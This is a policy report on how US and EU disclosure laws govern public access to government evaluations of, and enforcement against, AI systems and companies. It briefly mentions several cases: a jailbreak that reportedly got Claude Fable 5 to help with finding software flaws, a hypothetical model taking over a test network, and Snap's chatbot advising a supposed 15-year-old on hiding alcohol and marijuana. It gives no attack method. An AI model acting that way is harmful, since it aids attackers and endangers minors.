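For Exemption 3, the government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information about cyber threats and defences that companies share with the government. A list of weaknesses in a company's software would fit that description better than review rules written by officials.

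The government cites several privileges under Exemption 5. The deliberative process privilege seems a weak basis for withholding a framework the White House has called final. Exemption 5 also generally does not cover documents that agencies share with outside companies pursuing their own interests. The privilege for communications with the president is broader and can cover final documents. But in 2013 a judge in Washington refused to apply it to a presidential directive on foreign aid that officials had distributed widely within the government.

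Withholding the draft executive order is easier to defend. The draft predates the signed order by nine days and, according to the index, it includes discussion of authorities with the Justice Department's legal advisers. But it is the only record the government identified as covering the legal basis for the framework and the clearinghouse, so if the court upholds the exemption, the public will still not know what authority the government thinks it has for them.

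Exemption 4 may cover the lists of trusted partners, because the government says they come from AI companies' confidential customer lists. A judge would have to separate the companies' own information, such as a developer's list of customers, from the government's official decisions about which customers may use a powerful model.

Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these grounds by 6 November. A judge who doubted them could read all 60 pages privately. Protect Democracy would get no test results even if it won completely, because the records cover the procedure for reviewing models and the group excluded the classified benchmarks from its request. The records could show the public who examines a model and on what terms, but not whether any particular claim about a model's dangers is true.

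### Delays and backlogs

Protect Democracy waited 12 weeks from its first request to the October refusal, which is fast by current standards. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the federal government received a record 1.7 million requests in the 2025 fiscal year and that its backlog also reached a record. The Education Department took an average of 171 days to complete a simple request. Many reporters have given up on using FOIA except for books and other projects with similarly long deadlines.

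The White House offices in the Protect Democracy case are small. OSTP's *2026 Chief Freedom of Information Act Officer Annual Report* (2026) recorded 239 requests in fiscal year 2025. ONCD proposed its FOIA regulations only in March 2026, in *Implementing the Freedom of Information Act and Privacy Act* (2026). ONCD (2026) reported having a full-time contract specialist, with help from its other lawyers when necessary.

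Agencies face little penalty for missing a deadline. The requester can sue, but according to the Justice Department's guide, the delay alone does not entitle her to win. A lawsuit can move a request forward, as it may have done at OSTP, but most people can't afford one. By the time an ordinary request for the Larch file succeeded, the developer might have replaced the model and the agency might have retired the test. People could still use the records to check whether the agency had been right, but it would be too late to help anyone choosing a chatbot.

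### Duties to publish without a request

FOIA requires agencies to post some records even if no one requests them, including final decisions in individual cases, policy statements they have adopted, and certain records they have already released to someone. Exemptions still apply, and an agency may disagree that a document is final or sets policy.

The Information Quality Act, a provision that Congress passed in 2000, concerns the reliability of what agencies publish. Guidelines from the White House budget office require agencies to be especially open about influential scientific information, meaning information likely to affect important decisions. Agencies should normally disclose enough about their data and methods for qualified outsiders to reproduce the results. If privacy, trade secrets or other confidentiality rules prevent this, agencies should check the results especially rigorously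 and describe the checks.

The guidelines reach some claims about AI but not others:

- CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek is a published scientific analysis, and a warning about a widely used model could easily count as influential.
- An FTC complaint against an AI company is outside the guidelines, because they exclude court filings and the agency's own adjudications.
- A public warning from security agencies may be covered, but the agencies could withhold the intelligence behind it.
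- An instruction that only government employees receive is excluded, even if it tells them to remove a company's product.

People affected by an error can ask the agency to correct it. In principle, someone could use this procedure to challenge the puzzling dates in the security agencies' warning about distillation. The agencies could correct the dates or explain them without publishing any intelligence.

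Courts have done little to enforce the Information Quality Act. In *Salt Institute v. Leavitt* (2006), an industry group and the US Chamber of Commerce sought the data behind government statements that eating less salt lowers blood pressure. The federal appeals court in Virginia ruled against them, finding that the act gave them no legal right to the information or to its correctness. An agency can therefore publish a disputed claim and reject a request to correct it without having to defend that decision in court.

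The May 2025 order on "Gold Standard Science" is more demanding, because it calls for the data and models themselves. Its definition of scientific information includes engineering and statistics, so it could cover tests of AI models. But its terms create no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. Each agency investigates alleged violations itself, under a senior political appointee chosen by the agency's head. An outsider who thinks CAISI should have released the task-by-task results behind its comparison of GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 could complain, but could not sue under the order.

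FOIA is the only one of these laws that lets an outsider ask a judge to order the release of unpublished evidence. Anyone can request CAISI's completed evaluations without waiting for it to resume publishing. Developers could object to the release of their technical details, and the center could try to withhold unapproved reports as drafts. The scores the center produced itself would be harder to withhold, unless officials had classified them.

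## What the EU AI Act makes public and what it keeps confidential

European authorities can demand far more information from AI companies than CAISI can, but the EU AI Act requires them to publish only a small part of what they learn. Outsiders have to rely on a public database, summaries written by companies, some of the AI Office's decisions, and a separate law that lets people request EU documents, much as FOIA does in the United States.

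The Act has separate rules for AI systems and for general-purpose models. A system is a finished product, such as a hiring tool or a chatbot. The strictest rules for systems apply to "high-risk" ones, including many used in recruitment, credit scoring, policing and border control. The most capable general-purpose models count as posing "systemic risk", and their developers have extra duties.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has been in force since 27 July 2026. It amends the AI Act by postponing the main rules for high-risk systems and giving the AI Office new powers. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows the resulting dates.

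| Information | Who receives it | What the public must get | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation of a high-risk system | Authorities that ask for it | A short database entry, except for most police and border uses | 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| Reports of serious incidents with high-risk systems | A national authority or the AI Office | Nothing | In practice, the same dates |
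| Technical documentation of a general-purpose model | The AI Office, if it asks | A summary of the training data | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| The AI Office's own tests of general-purpose models | The AI Office | Nothing | 2 August 2026 |
| The AI Office's decisions about systems it supervises | The company | The parties' names and the main content | 2 August 2026 |

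The rules on incident reports and the database formally began to apply in August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system don't apply until December 2027, so companies have little to report or register before then. Systems already on the market at that point will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

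### What authorities can demand

Suppose a company sells a hiring tool called Alder. Once the high-risk rules apply, the company will have to document how it designed and tested Alder, where the training data came from and how accurate the tool is. It will have to keep these records for ten years.

The market surveillance authority can see all of this documentation and the data sets used to train and test Alder, as far as its work requires. *Article 74* gives it access to the source code only if it needs the code to judge whether Alder complies with the Act and has already tried tests based on the documentation and data.

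Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can use this evidence too. If an equality body suspects that Alder unfairly rejects older applicants, Article 77 lets it request information from the market surveillance authority. The authority must ask the company for any necessary information it doesn't already have. The original wording, in the European Commission's *Article 77*, covered only documentation about certain high-risk systems, but the amended article also covers other systems and other information. If a high-risk system's documentation doesn't settle the matter, the equality body can ask the authority to organise a test.

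Two public bodies could therefore have statistics showing that Alder discriminates, while the people it rejected have none. A rejected applicant can ask the employer to explain the tool's role in her case, but she won't learn from the answer whether the tool treats older people worse in general.

The AI Office supervises most AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model, as well as AI built into very large online platforms. If the developer of Larch, the hypothetical chatbot, had built its own model, the office would normally supervise Larch. It could demand information, inspect the company's premises, order staff to explain how Larch works, and require the company to preserve data.

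Article 91 lets the Commission, acting through the AI Office, demand a model's technical documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Under Article 92, the AI Office can test the model if the documents are insufficient or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It can request access to the source code and appoint independent experts to do the testing. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

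These powers weaken the argument that an evaluator who publishes criticism will lose access to models. A developer that resents the AI Office can be slow or unhelpful, but it can't lawfully refuse it access.

### After a serious incident

Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider of a high-risk system, meaning the company that develops it and puts it on the market, normally has 15 days to report a serious incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure or was a widespread infringement.

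The provider must then investigate. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later investigation of the causes. Without this rule, a developer could retrain a chatbot overnight and leave nobody able to reproduce what went wrong, which is a common problem in AI investigations.

Article 73 requires the authority to take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report and to notify the Commission. It doesn't require anyone to tell the public, so a newspaper that learned of an incident from a victim might not find a published list of similar cases.

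### The public database and its closed section

Providers of high-risk systems must register them in an EU database. Anyone will be able to look up Alder's purpose, a short description of its data and logic, its instructions for use, the countries where the company sells it, and whether the company has recalled it. Public bodies that use high-risk systems must add a summary of how those systems might affect fundamental rights.

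The entries come from companies and users, so they describe a system before anyone has made any allegations about it. A reader could learn that Alder was no longer on the market, but not what tests led the authority to act against it.

A provider can decide that its hiring tool isn't high-risk because, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task. It must still register the tool and state which exemption it relies on. Before the Digital Omnibus, it also had to summarise its reasons and list the countries where it sold the tool. The Commission had wanted to abolish registration for these systems, but the EU's data protection authorities objected. In the final law, published by EUR-Lex, the legislators call registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" but say that the old requirements were disproportionate. Authorities can still request the company's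 full assessment. Journalists will be able to use the database to find companies that have exempted themselves, but won't find the companies' reasons there.

Article 71 of the EU AI Act keeps some entries in the EU database of high-risk AI systems from public view. Providers register high-risk systems for law enforcement, migration or border control, including biometric systems used for those purposes, in a closed section. Only the Commission and certain national authorities can read these entries, which also contain fewer details. The public will therefore be able to look up software that ranks job applicants' CVs, but not software that assesses asylum applications. Entries about tests of high-risk systems in real-world conditions are also closed to the public, unless the provider agrees to open them.

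### Article 78, clause by clause

Article 78 is the Act's main rule on confidentiality, and it has applied since 2 August 2025. Its first clause binds the Commission, national authorities, the organisations that certify AI systems, and everyone else who helps to apply the Act. They must respect the confidentiality of information "obtained in carrying out their tasks and activities". The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78* lists five interests they must protect in particular:

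- intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code;
- the effective implementation of the Act, especially inspections, investigations and audits;
- public and national security;
- criminal and administrative proceedings;
- classified information.

The first interest has an exception, taken from the EU's directive on trade secrets. It covers cases such as journalists exercising freedom of expression and people revealing wrongdoing to protect the public. According to the European Commission's *Recital 167*, confidentiality is meant to ensure "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities. National authorities will share a company's files more readily if they expect other authorities to keep those files confidential.

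The second clause requires authorities to request only strictly necessary data, store it securely, and delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose they collected it for. Deletion protects companies from leaks, but it can destroy evidence that outsiders might later want to check. If the AI Office condemned Larch, closed the case and deleted the chatbot's answers, a researcher who doubted the marking two years later would have nothing to examine. An authority could reduce this problem by including independent checks among its purposes for collecting the data.

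The third clause concerns police and migration authorities. It covers confidential information that regulators have exchanged about high-risk systems these authorities use. If disclosing the information would endanger public and national security, regulators must first consult the regulator that supplied it and the authority using the system, but they do not need the consent of either. If a police or immigration authority has built its own system, the technical documentation stays on its premises. The market surveillance authority can examine or copy it there immediately, but only through staff with the right security clearance.

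The last two clauses of Article 78 limit secrecy. The first preserves the authorities' rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings. The second lets the Commission and EU countries share confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it.

### May an authority publish its own findings?

A company that gave the AI Office a description of its safeguards could clearly rely on Article 78 to keep it confidential. Its position is weaker if the office runs its own test and finds that Larch helped with 62% of malicious requests, because in ordinary language the office produced that score rather than obtained it. A US appeals court made a similar distinction when it refused to let the Federal Reserve treat its own loan records as other people's secrets.

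The company could reply that the office obtained the score by testing, which is one of the office's "tasks and activities". Even if a court agreed, the office might still be able to publish the score. Article 78 requires authorities to protect the listed interests when they handle information, and a score of 62% reveals no source code and probably no trade secret. Publishing a working jailbreak, however, could endanger public security. The office might also have to delay publishing the score if doing so would disrupt its investigation.

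Other rules support publication. The EU's general law on market surveillance, Regulation 2019/1020, requires authorities to be highly transparent and to give the public any information they consider relevant to protecting users. The AI Act applies this law to AI systems, and the Digital Omnibus extended the duty to the AI Office. But the authorities decide what is relevant, so an outsider would struggle to use this rule to obtain a particular test result.

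Courts have dealt with similar questions in cartel cases. Bank Austria sued to stop the Commission from publishing a decision fining it for fixing interest rates and charges with other banks. In 2006 the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, held that information counts as secret only if few people know it, disclosure could cause serious harm, and the interest in secrecy objectively deserves protection. The court found that a company's interest in hiding details of its offence doesn't deserve protection, so the Commission could publish.

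A year later the same court protected Pergan, a chemicals company. The Commission had described Pergan as a cartel member in the reasoning of a decision, but had not formally found it guilty because too much time had passed. Pergan therefore could not challenge the accusation in court, and the judges ruled that the Commission could not publish it.

By analogy, the AI Office could probably publish a finding against Larch's developer in a formal decision that the developer can appeal. It would have less justification for putting an accusation against a rival chatbot in a footnote. Article 78 is better read as allowing, but not requiring, authorities to publish their own findings once they have removed protected details.

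### The decisions that the AI Office must publish

The Digital Omnibus created a duty for the office to publish certain decisions about the AI systems it supervises. When the office finds that a company has broken the Act, or makes a company's promises legally binding, it must publish the parties' names and the main content of the decision, including any penalty. The duty also seems to cover decisions to close a case for lack of grounds for action, because they come under the same article. Publishing these could help other companies, which learned a good deal from the UK regulator's published decision to clear Snap.

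"Main content" probably means the conclusion and a summary of the reasoning. The company receives much more. The office must send it preliminary findings before reaching a decision and let it see the file on terms the two sides negotiate. But the company can't see the office's internal documents or its correspondence with national authorities.

The Act has no equivalent duty for general-purpose models. Articles 88 to 94 and 101, which cover their supervision, don't require the AI Office to publish its evaluations, binding commitments or fines. The article on fines provides only for informing the European Artificial Intelligence Board, a body of national representatives, "as appropriate". The AI Office would therefore have to publish a decision if it found that the Larch chatbot broke the rules, but not if it found that the model behind Larch posed a systemic risk and fined the developer.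 The Commission usually announces large fines, so it probably wouldn't keep one secret, but its press release might not include any test results.

The Commission must publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk, while protecting business secrets. The Digital Omnibus also requires it to publish its assessment of whether the Act's codes of practice are adequate. Neither document has to include the AI Office's findings from testing a particular model.

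### What developers send the AI Office under the code of practice

Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the rules for general-purpose models. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed all of it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Developers that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

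If a developer of a model with systemic risk signs the code, it must write a safety framework explaining how it will assess and manage risks. It must also prepare a report on each such model, normally before release. The AI Office receives unredacted copies of both. The model report covers evaluation results, safeguards and why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the office can interpret the scores itself.

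The public gets less, since developers must publish summaries of the framework and the model report only "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The summary of a model report must include high-level descriptions of the results and the safeguards. For ordinary technical documentation, the code only encourages developers to consider publishing it.

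Under the code, the AI Office thus gets the method, detailed results and some raw data, and everyone else gets a summary. This is a tiered system in which the accused company writes the public tier. Suppose Larch 2's developer told the office that its model had taken over a test network in 14 of 40 attempts, and told the public that it had "some capability" in this area. The AI Office could see how much the summary left out, but the code doesn't require it to correct the public's impression. The Act itself requires only one detailed public disclosure from all developers of general-purpose models, a summary of their training data, which helps copyright owners more than people who want to know whether a model is dangerous.

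### Requesting documents under Regulation 1049/2001

A model report becomes a Commission document once the AI Office holds it, so people can request it under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's law on public access to documents. The right belongs to EU citizens and to people and organisations based in the EU, who don't need to give a reason. The regulation also covers documents the Commission wrote, including the AI Office's evaluations.

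The Commission has 15 working days to answer a request for documents, and can extend this by another 15 in exceptional cases. If it refuses, the requester can ask it to reconsider under the same time limits. The requester can then sue in the General Court or complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates bad administration but can't issue binding orders. The court can read the disputed documents privately. It can annul the refusal, after which the Commission must decide again, but it can't order the documents' release as an American judge can in a FOIA case.

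The regulation has three main groups of exceptions:

| What disclosure would harm | Can a public interest override it? | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Public security, defence, international relations or privacy | No | A working method of attacking power stations |
| Commercial interests, court proceedings, legal advice, or inspections, investigations and audits | Yes | A developer's account of how its safeguards work |
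| The institution's own decision-making, if the harm would be serious | Yes | A draft in which testers disagree about a score |

Even if an exception applies, the Commission must release any part of the document that the exception doesn't cover. Most exceptions last no longer than 30 years, though commercial secrets and private information can stay confidential for longer.

The EU exception for commercial interests isn't limited to information from outside the government, as FOIA's exemption for business secrets is, so the Commission could use it to withhold the score from a test it ran itself. It would have to explain how releasing the score would harm an interest that deserves protection, and the Bank Austria ruling suggests that a company's embarrassment over its own misconduct isn't enough.

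Investigation files are harder to obtain. Normally the Commission has to examine each document and explain what harm its release would cause. But in 2010 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, allowed the Commission to presume that releasing documents from its investigations of government subsidies would be harmful. The companies involved had no right to see those files, and the court reasoned that they should not be able to get them through the access law. Judges later accepted similar presumptions for merger and cartel files. For mergers, the presumption can apply even after the investigation ends.

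The AI Office could argue for the same treatment. The Digital Omnibus strengthens its position by limiting what even the accused company may see in the file. If the courts agreed, the office could refuse a request for the whole Larch file without reviewing each document. A requester would have to show that the presumption didn't cover a particular document, or that an overriding public interest justified its release. General appeals to transparency have rarely been enough to establish such an interest.

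An EU institution that can presume a document is confidential may still choose to release it. In 2020 the Court of Justice upheld the European Medicines Agency's decision to release a report on a drug trial despite the manufacturer's objections, finding that the agency didn't have to presume such reports were confidential. The AI Office could also choose to release documents, within the limits of Article 78.

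Legislators can also decide in advance that the public interest in disclosure outweighs commercial confidentiality. EU environmental law does this for information that relates to emissions into the environment. The General Court applied that rule in 2019 when it annulled the European Food Safety Authority's refusal to release parts of studies on whether the weedkiller glyphosate causes cancer. No EU law applies the same rule to information about the dangers of AI.

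Regulation 1049/2001 doesn't cover national authorities. Anyone who wanted the file on Alder would have to request it under the freedom of information law of the country whose authority held it, so the same finding might be available in one EU country and not in another.

### The iBorderCtrl case

The best-known dispute over access to EU documents about an AI system concerned iBorderCtrl, a research project on automated border checks. The EU gave it about €4.5 million between 2016 and 2019. In one part of the system, an animated border guard questioned travellers through a webcam while software looked for tiny facial movements that supposedly revealed lies. In an early test on about 30 people, the software was right about three-quarters of the time. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 250 of every 1,000 honest travellers as lying.

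In November 2018 Patrick Breyer, a German civil liberties campaigner who would soon join the European Parliament, asked the agency that managed the grant for documents showing how it had approved the project. He also asked for the researchers' reports, including their ethical and legal assessments. The agency released some of the material but withheld most of it to protect the commercial interests of the companies and universities involved.

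Breyer sued, and in December 2021 the General Court ruled partly in his favour. The agency had to respond to his request for the documents about the project's approval, which it had failed to deal with. It also had to release passages discussing the ethics and legality of such technology in general, but it could withhold passages about the project's own tools and methods, including ethical and legal assessments specific to them.

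Breyer argued that an overriding public interest justified full release, because the public was paying for a technology that could threaten people's rights. The court accepted that people had an interest in debating whether governments should fund or use such systems, but found that they could do so using the results the researchers had to publish. It also stressed that iBorderCtrl was only a research project. The Court of Justice dismissed Breyer's appeal in September 2023.

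The court's answer works only if researchers fully report their own failures, which they have reasons not to do, and if the debate can wait. Breyer's case took almost five years, and the project had ended long before the final ruling. But the ruling also separated general analysis from technical secrets, which could help people who request AI Office documents. A discussion of why a lie detector might treat disabled travellers unfairly would be easier to obtain than a description of how a particular detector works.

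The judgment leaves open what would happen if a government used such a system on real travellers. The public interest would be stronger, because people could lose their freedom to travel if the software made a mistake. But they wouldn't automatically learn much under the AI Act, which classifies lie detectors for border control as high-risk, so the provider would register one in the closed section of the database.

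### Criticism and defence of the Act's balance

Critics of the Act object most strongly to the closed section. In 2024 the #ProtectNotSurveil coalition, which campaigns for the rights of migrants, condemned the Act for exempting police and migration authorities from public transparency. These authorities can detain or deport people, so their mistakes are among the most serious, and many of those affected can't easily complain or sue. Supporters reply that criminals and smugglers could study the entries to learn how to avoid detection. That is a good reason to hide how a system works, but a weaker one to hide that the system exists or who sells it.

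Business secrecy could also hamper the authorities themselves. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes the problem as weighing investigative needs against "constitutionally protected commercial confidentiality". It also notes that AI providers spread their operations across jurisdictions, but argues that the Act's broad scope limits their chances of avoiding it. The Act applies to companies that put systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based. Its limits on access to source code show that legislators took trade secrets seriously even when only officials would see them.

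Defenders of confidentiality can argue that it helps make the Act's strong powers acceptable, because companies would have more reason to fight every demand for data in court if they expected the data to become public. That is a reason to keep training data and source code secret, but it doesn't justify requiring the AI Office to publish its decisions about chatbots while letting it withhold its findings about the models behind them.

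The Act also provides for a scientific panel of independent experts who could check some of this evidence. They must publish their interests and may not take instructions from anyone. They can warn the AI Office about dangerous models, and the Commission can appoint them to carry out evaluations. But the Commission selects them, they must follow confidentiality rules, and the Act doesn't require anyone to publish their warnings. The Commission could keep most of the evidence secret and still let the panel state publicly whether it supported a finding. The Commission could also publish the score, the number of trials and the method. Article 78 doesn't appear to forbid publishing any of these.

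## Accusing or restricting a company on evidence the public cannot see

Disclosure laws leave officials much choice about what to show the public when they accuse a company. The FTC showed almost nothing when it accused Snap on 16 January 2025, four days before President Trump took office. It announced that it had sent the Justice Department a complaint about the "risks and harms" that My AI, Snapchat's chatbot, allegedly posed to young users, but it did not release the complaint.

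### The Snap referral

*Statement of the Federal Trade Commission In the Matter of Snap, Inc* (2025) says the investigation grew out of a check on whether Snap was obeying a 2014 settlement. The commissioners had found "reason to believe" that Snap was breaking the law or about to break it, which is the legal threshold for bringing a case, not a finding of guilt. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Refers Snap Case Over AI Chatbot to Justice Department* (2025) reports that the FTC has to refer a case to the Justice Department if a company has violated a settlement or if the agency wants civil penalties. The complaint would therefore become public only if someone later filed it in court.

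The majority acknowledged that the FTC does not usually reveal referrals. It justified revealing this one only by saying that doing so was in the public interest, and it didn't explain why. Three commissioners voted for the statement, and the FTC recorded the two Republicans as absent.

Both Republican commissioners objected in writing. Ferguson argued that the complaint misread the law and conflicted with the First Amendment, but said he could not analyse its problems in detail because it was not public (*Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson In the Matter of Snap, Inc*, 2025). Holyoak called the disclosure unusual and accused the outgoing majority of rushing (*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, 2025); the commission had voted on more than 30 matters since 1 January.

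Snap replied that the FTC "lacks concrete evidence", according to Reuters' *US FTC refers complaint about Snapchat use of AI chatbot* (2025). Snap could hardly say more because the public could not read the complaint. The FTC's announcement was the kind of adverse publicity Gellhorn had criticised half a century earlier, although Reuters reported that Snap's shares dipped only briefly.

The FTC's announcement about Snap's chatbot was too vague to work as a warning. Parents did not learn what the chatbot had done, how old the children were, or whether Snap had fixed the problem. Seven months earlier, the UK's data protection regulator had published a decision clearing Snap's risk assessment for the same chatbot. Readers could not tell whether the FTC had found something new or was applying a different law to the same facts. The FTC could have named the type of harm without exposing a witness.

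The announcement did let people ask what became of the complaint. Newsio's *FTC commissioner questions status of Snap AI chatbot complaint* (2025) reports that Rebecca Slaughter, a commissioner who had voted for the referral, said on television in September 2025 that "the public does not know what has happened to that complaint". The Justice Department did not immediately respond to a request for comment, and Snap declined to comment. The FOIA exemption for open law enforcement cases would probably cover the complaint.

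West Virginia's attorney general was more specific when he sued Snap over My AI in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *West Virginia Sues Snap Over Snapchat and Its My AI Chatbot* (2026) reports that his complaint cites tests by *The Washington Post*. In one, the chatbot advised a user who claimed to be 15 on hiding the smell of alcohol and marijuana. The complaint also alleges that My AI can use a child's location even when the child has hidden it from friends. The state has not proved these claims, and Snap may have changed the chatbot since the tests. But readers can look up the newspaper's account. The state could also describe the conversations without exposing a real child, because the testers were posing as children.

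### Early results on surveillance pricing

The day after the Snap announcement, the FTC published early results from a study of surveillance pricing, the use of personal data to set prices for particular customers. In July 2024 it had ordered eight companies that supply pricing tools or advice to answer questions. FTC (2025) summarizes what staff learned from documents supplied by six of those companies, including Mastercard and McKinsey.

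The staff wanted to involve researchers early and inform the public about a fast-changing market, and they compared the summaries to scientific preprints. Lina Khan, who chaired the commission, said Americans "deserve to know" how companies use their data to set prices, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Urges Continued Research Into ‘Surveillance Pricing’*.

According to the summaries, the six companies had at least 250 clients between them. Several claimed that their tools raised clients' revenue by 2–5% or profit margins by 1–4%, but they had a commercial interest in making the tools look effective.

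Most of the examples are hypothetical. In one, a shop shows more expensive baby thermometers to a new parent. In another, a betting site notices that a visitor is about to leave and shows a pop-up of popular sporting events. The staff did not say whether any client had done these things, or how many of the 250 clients set prices for individuals. Readers therefore couldn't check the FTC's announcement that retailers "frequently use" personal information this way, which Retail Brew quoted in *New FTC chair shuts down public comment on retailers’ surveillance pricing* (2025).

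The comparison to preprints is also generous to the summaries, because a preprint normally lets other researchers examine the method and often the data. Many footnotes in the summaries contain only the words "Respondent Document Submission" followed by a blank, because the FTC had to protect the companies' secrets. The staff added that they were not suggesting that anyone had broken the law, and that some of the companies denied that their tools set individual prices.

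In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), which Holyoak joined, Ferguson supported the study but wanted the commission to finish it before publishing. He argued that publishing hypothetical cases "rather than robust factual findings" could damage trust in the FTC's research. Companies might also cooperate less if they feared that the agency would release damaging information before they had supplied all the relevant data. The FTC can ask a court to enforce its orders, though a reluctant company can still answer slowly and narrowly.

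Ferguson became chair and closed public comment on the subject within a week after it opened. By August 2026 the FTC had not released a full report, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). That month the commission proposed a policy on personalised pricing that did not include the study's results. The proposal has hypothetical cases of its own, such as a grocer that charges a customer more for milk because data show that several children live in her home. Hypothetical cases are more appropriate there because the commission was explaining how it interprets the law, not reporting what companies do.

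In October the FTC (2026) began another study of personalised pricing. It ordered nine companies, including Delta, Uber and Walmart, to explain how they use personal data to set prices or pay (Smalley, 2026, *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay*). Although Ferguson had good reasons to prefer a finished report, the public might have seen nothing from the first study if the majority had waited for one.

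### The Rite Aid complaint

The FTC can be much more informative when it files a case itself. Its December 2023 complaint against Rite Aid describes a facial recognition system that the pharmacy chain used in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020. Rite Aid built a database of tens of thousands of images of people it suspected of theft or other misconduct. Many of the images were of poor quality and came from security cameras or employees' phones. When the software matched a customer to an image, staff might follow the customer, search her, order her to leave or call the police.

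Over five days, the system sent more than 900 alerts about a single image, from more than 130 shops across the country. Readers can tell that most of those alerts must have been wrong without seeing the software's code. The complaint also describes employees searching an 11-year-old girl after a false match, and calling the police about a Black woman after the software matched her to a picture of a blonde white woman. According to the FTC, false matches were more likely in areas where the largest group was Black or Asian than in areas where it was white.

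The complaint refers to thousands of false matches, but readers can't work out what share of all alerts these were, partly because Rite Aid allegedly never measured the system's accuracy. No court tested the evidence, because Rite Aid settled. The company accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance, but said that it fundamentally disagreed with the allegations and that they concerned a pilot in a limited number of shops.

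Even so, the public knew what the FTC was accusing Rite Aid of, and other retailers could compare their own systems with the one in the complaint. The FTC disclosed this much without naming the customers. It had also finished drafting its complaint against Snap, so protecting an incomplete investigation doesn't fully explain why it didn't describe the harm. The agency customarily keeps referrals secret until someone files them, but it made a limited exception to name Snap.

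### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Friday 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Fortune (2026). *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

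The public learned the reasons piecemeal, mostly from people outside the government. A US official confirmed that the directive existed. Anthropic said in a statement, reported in Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive*, that the directive did not specify the national security concerns. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak that could get Fable 5 to help with certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding software flaws. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the company said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

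Sy and Hudgins reported for PBS that on that Friday Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, had told White House officials that researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models, but also develops competing ones. Its researchers may have been right, but the public has more need to see how the government checked an accusation when it comes from a company with several interests in the outcome.

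Anthropic called the problem minor and said other companies' models had it too. Amrith Ramkumar of *The Wall Street Journal* told PBS that many cybersecurity experts who had seen Amazon's report agreed that other models could do similar things, and thought the government had overreacted. Dozens of researchers and technology workers made the same complaint in an open letter. So some outside experts had read the evidence, but nobody had appointed them to review it, and the public heard their opinion second-hand.

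Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government had not published the order, the reason for it or its legal basis. The most likely basis was a 2018 export control law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company in a private letter that it needs a licence. The department has often sent such letters to companies that export chips to China, but it had never used one so broadly. Because the Defense Department had been in dispute with Anthropic since February, some people suspected that the order was a punishment. *Just Security* suggested that Commerce could end the speculation by explaining the threat, what would remove it, and whether other models were likely to have the same weakness.

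Officials had a good reason to keep the jailbreak secret, but they could have answered the last of those questions without revealing it. Suppose they had tried the jailbreak with the same 50 requests on Fable 5 and two rival models. If it worked 45 times on Fable 5 and 5 times on each rival, that would have supported restricting only Anthropic. If it worked 45 times on all three, the order would have been either unnecessary or too narrow. Officials might have needed to warn the rival developers before publishing the second result, but that would have delayed publication by only days or weeks.

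The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required". Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that the decision followed a Commerce Department review of the security concerns.

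Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Like the earlier order, his post gave a conclusion without the evidence for it, so users could not tell whether the model had been dangerous on 12 June, whether it was any safer on 1 July, or whether officials had simply changed their minds.

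### How a judge tested the government's reasons

The government had taken other measures against Anthropic earlier in the year, and those went to court. Anthropic had wanted safeguards to keep the Defense Department from using its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. When talks failed, President Trump banned the company's products across the government, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk to national security.

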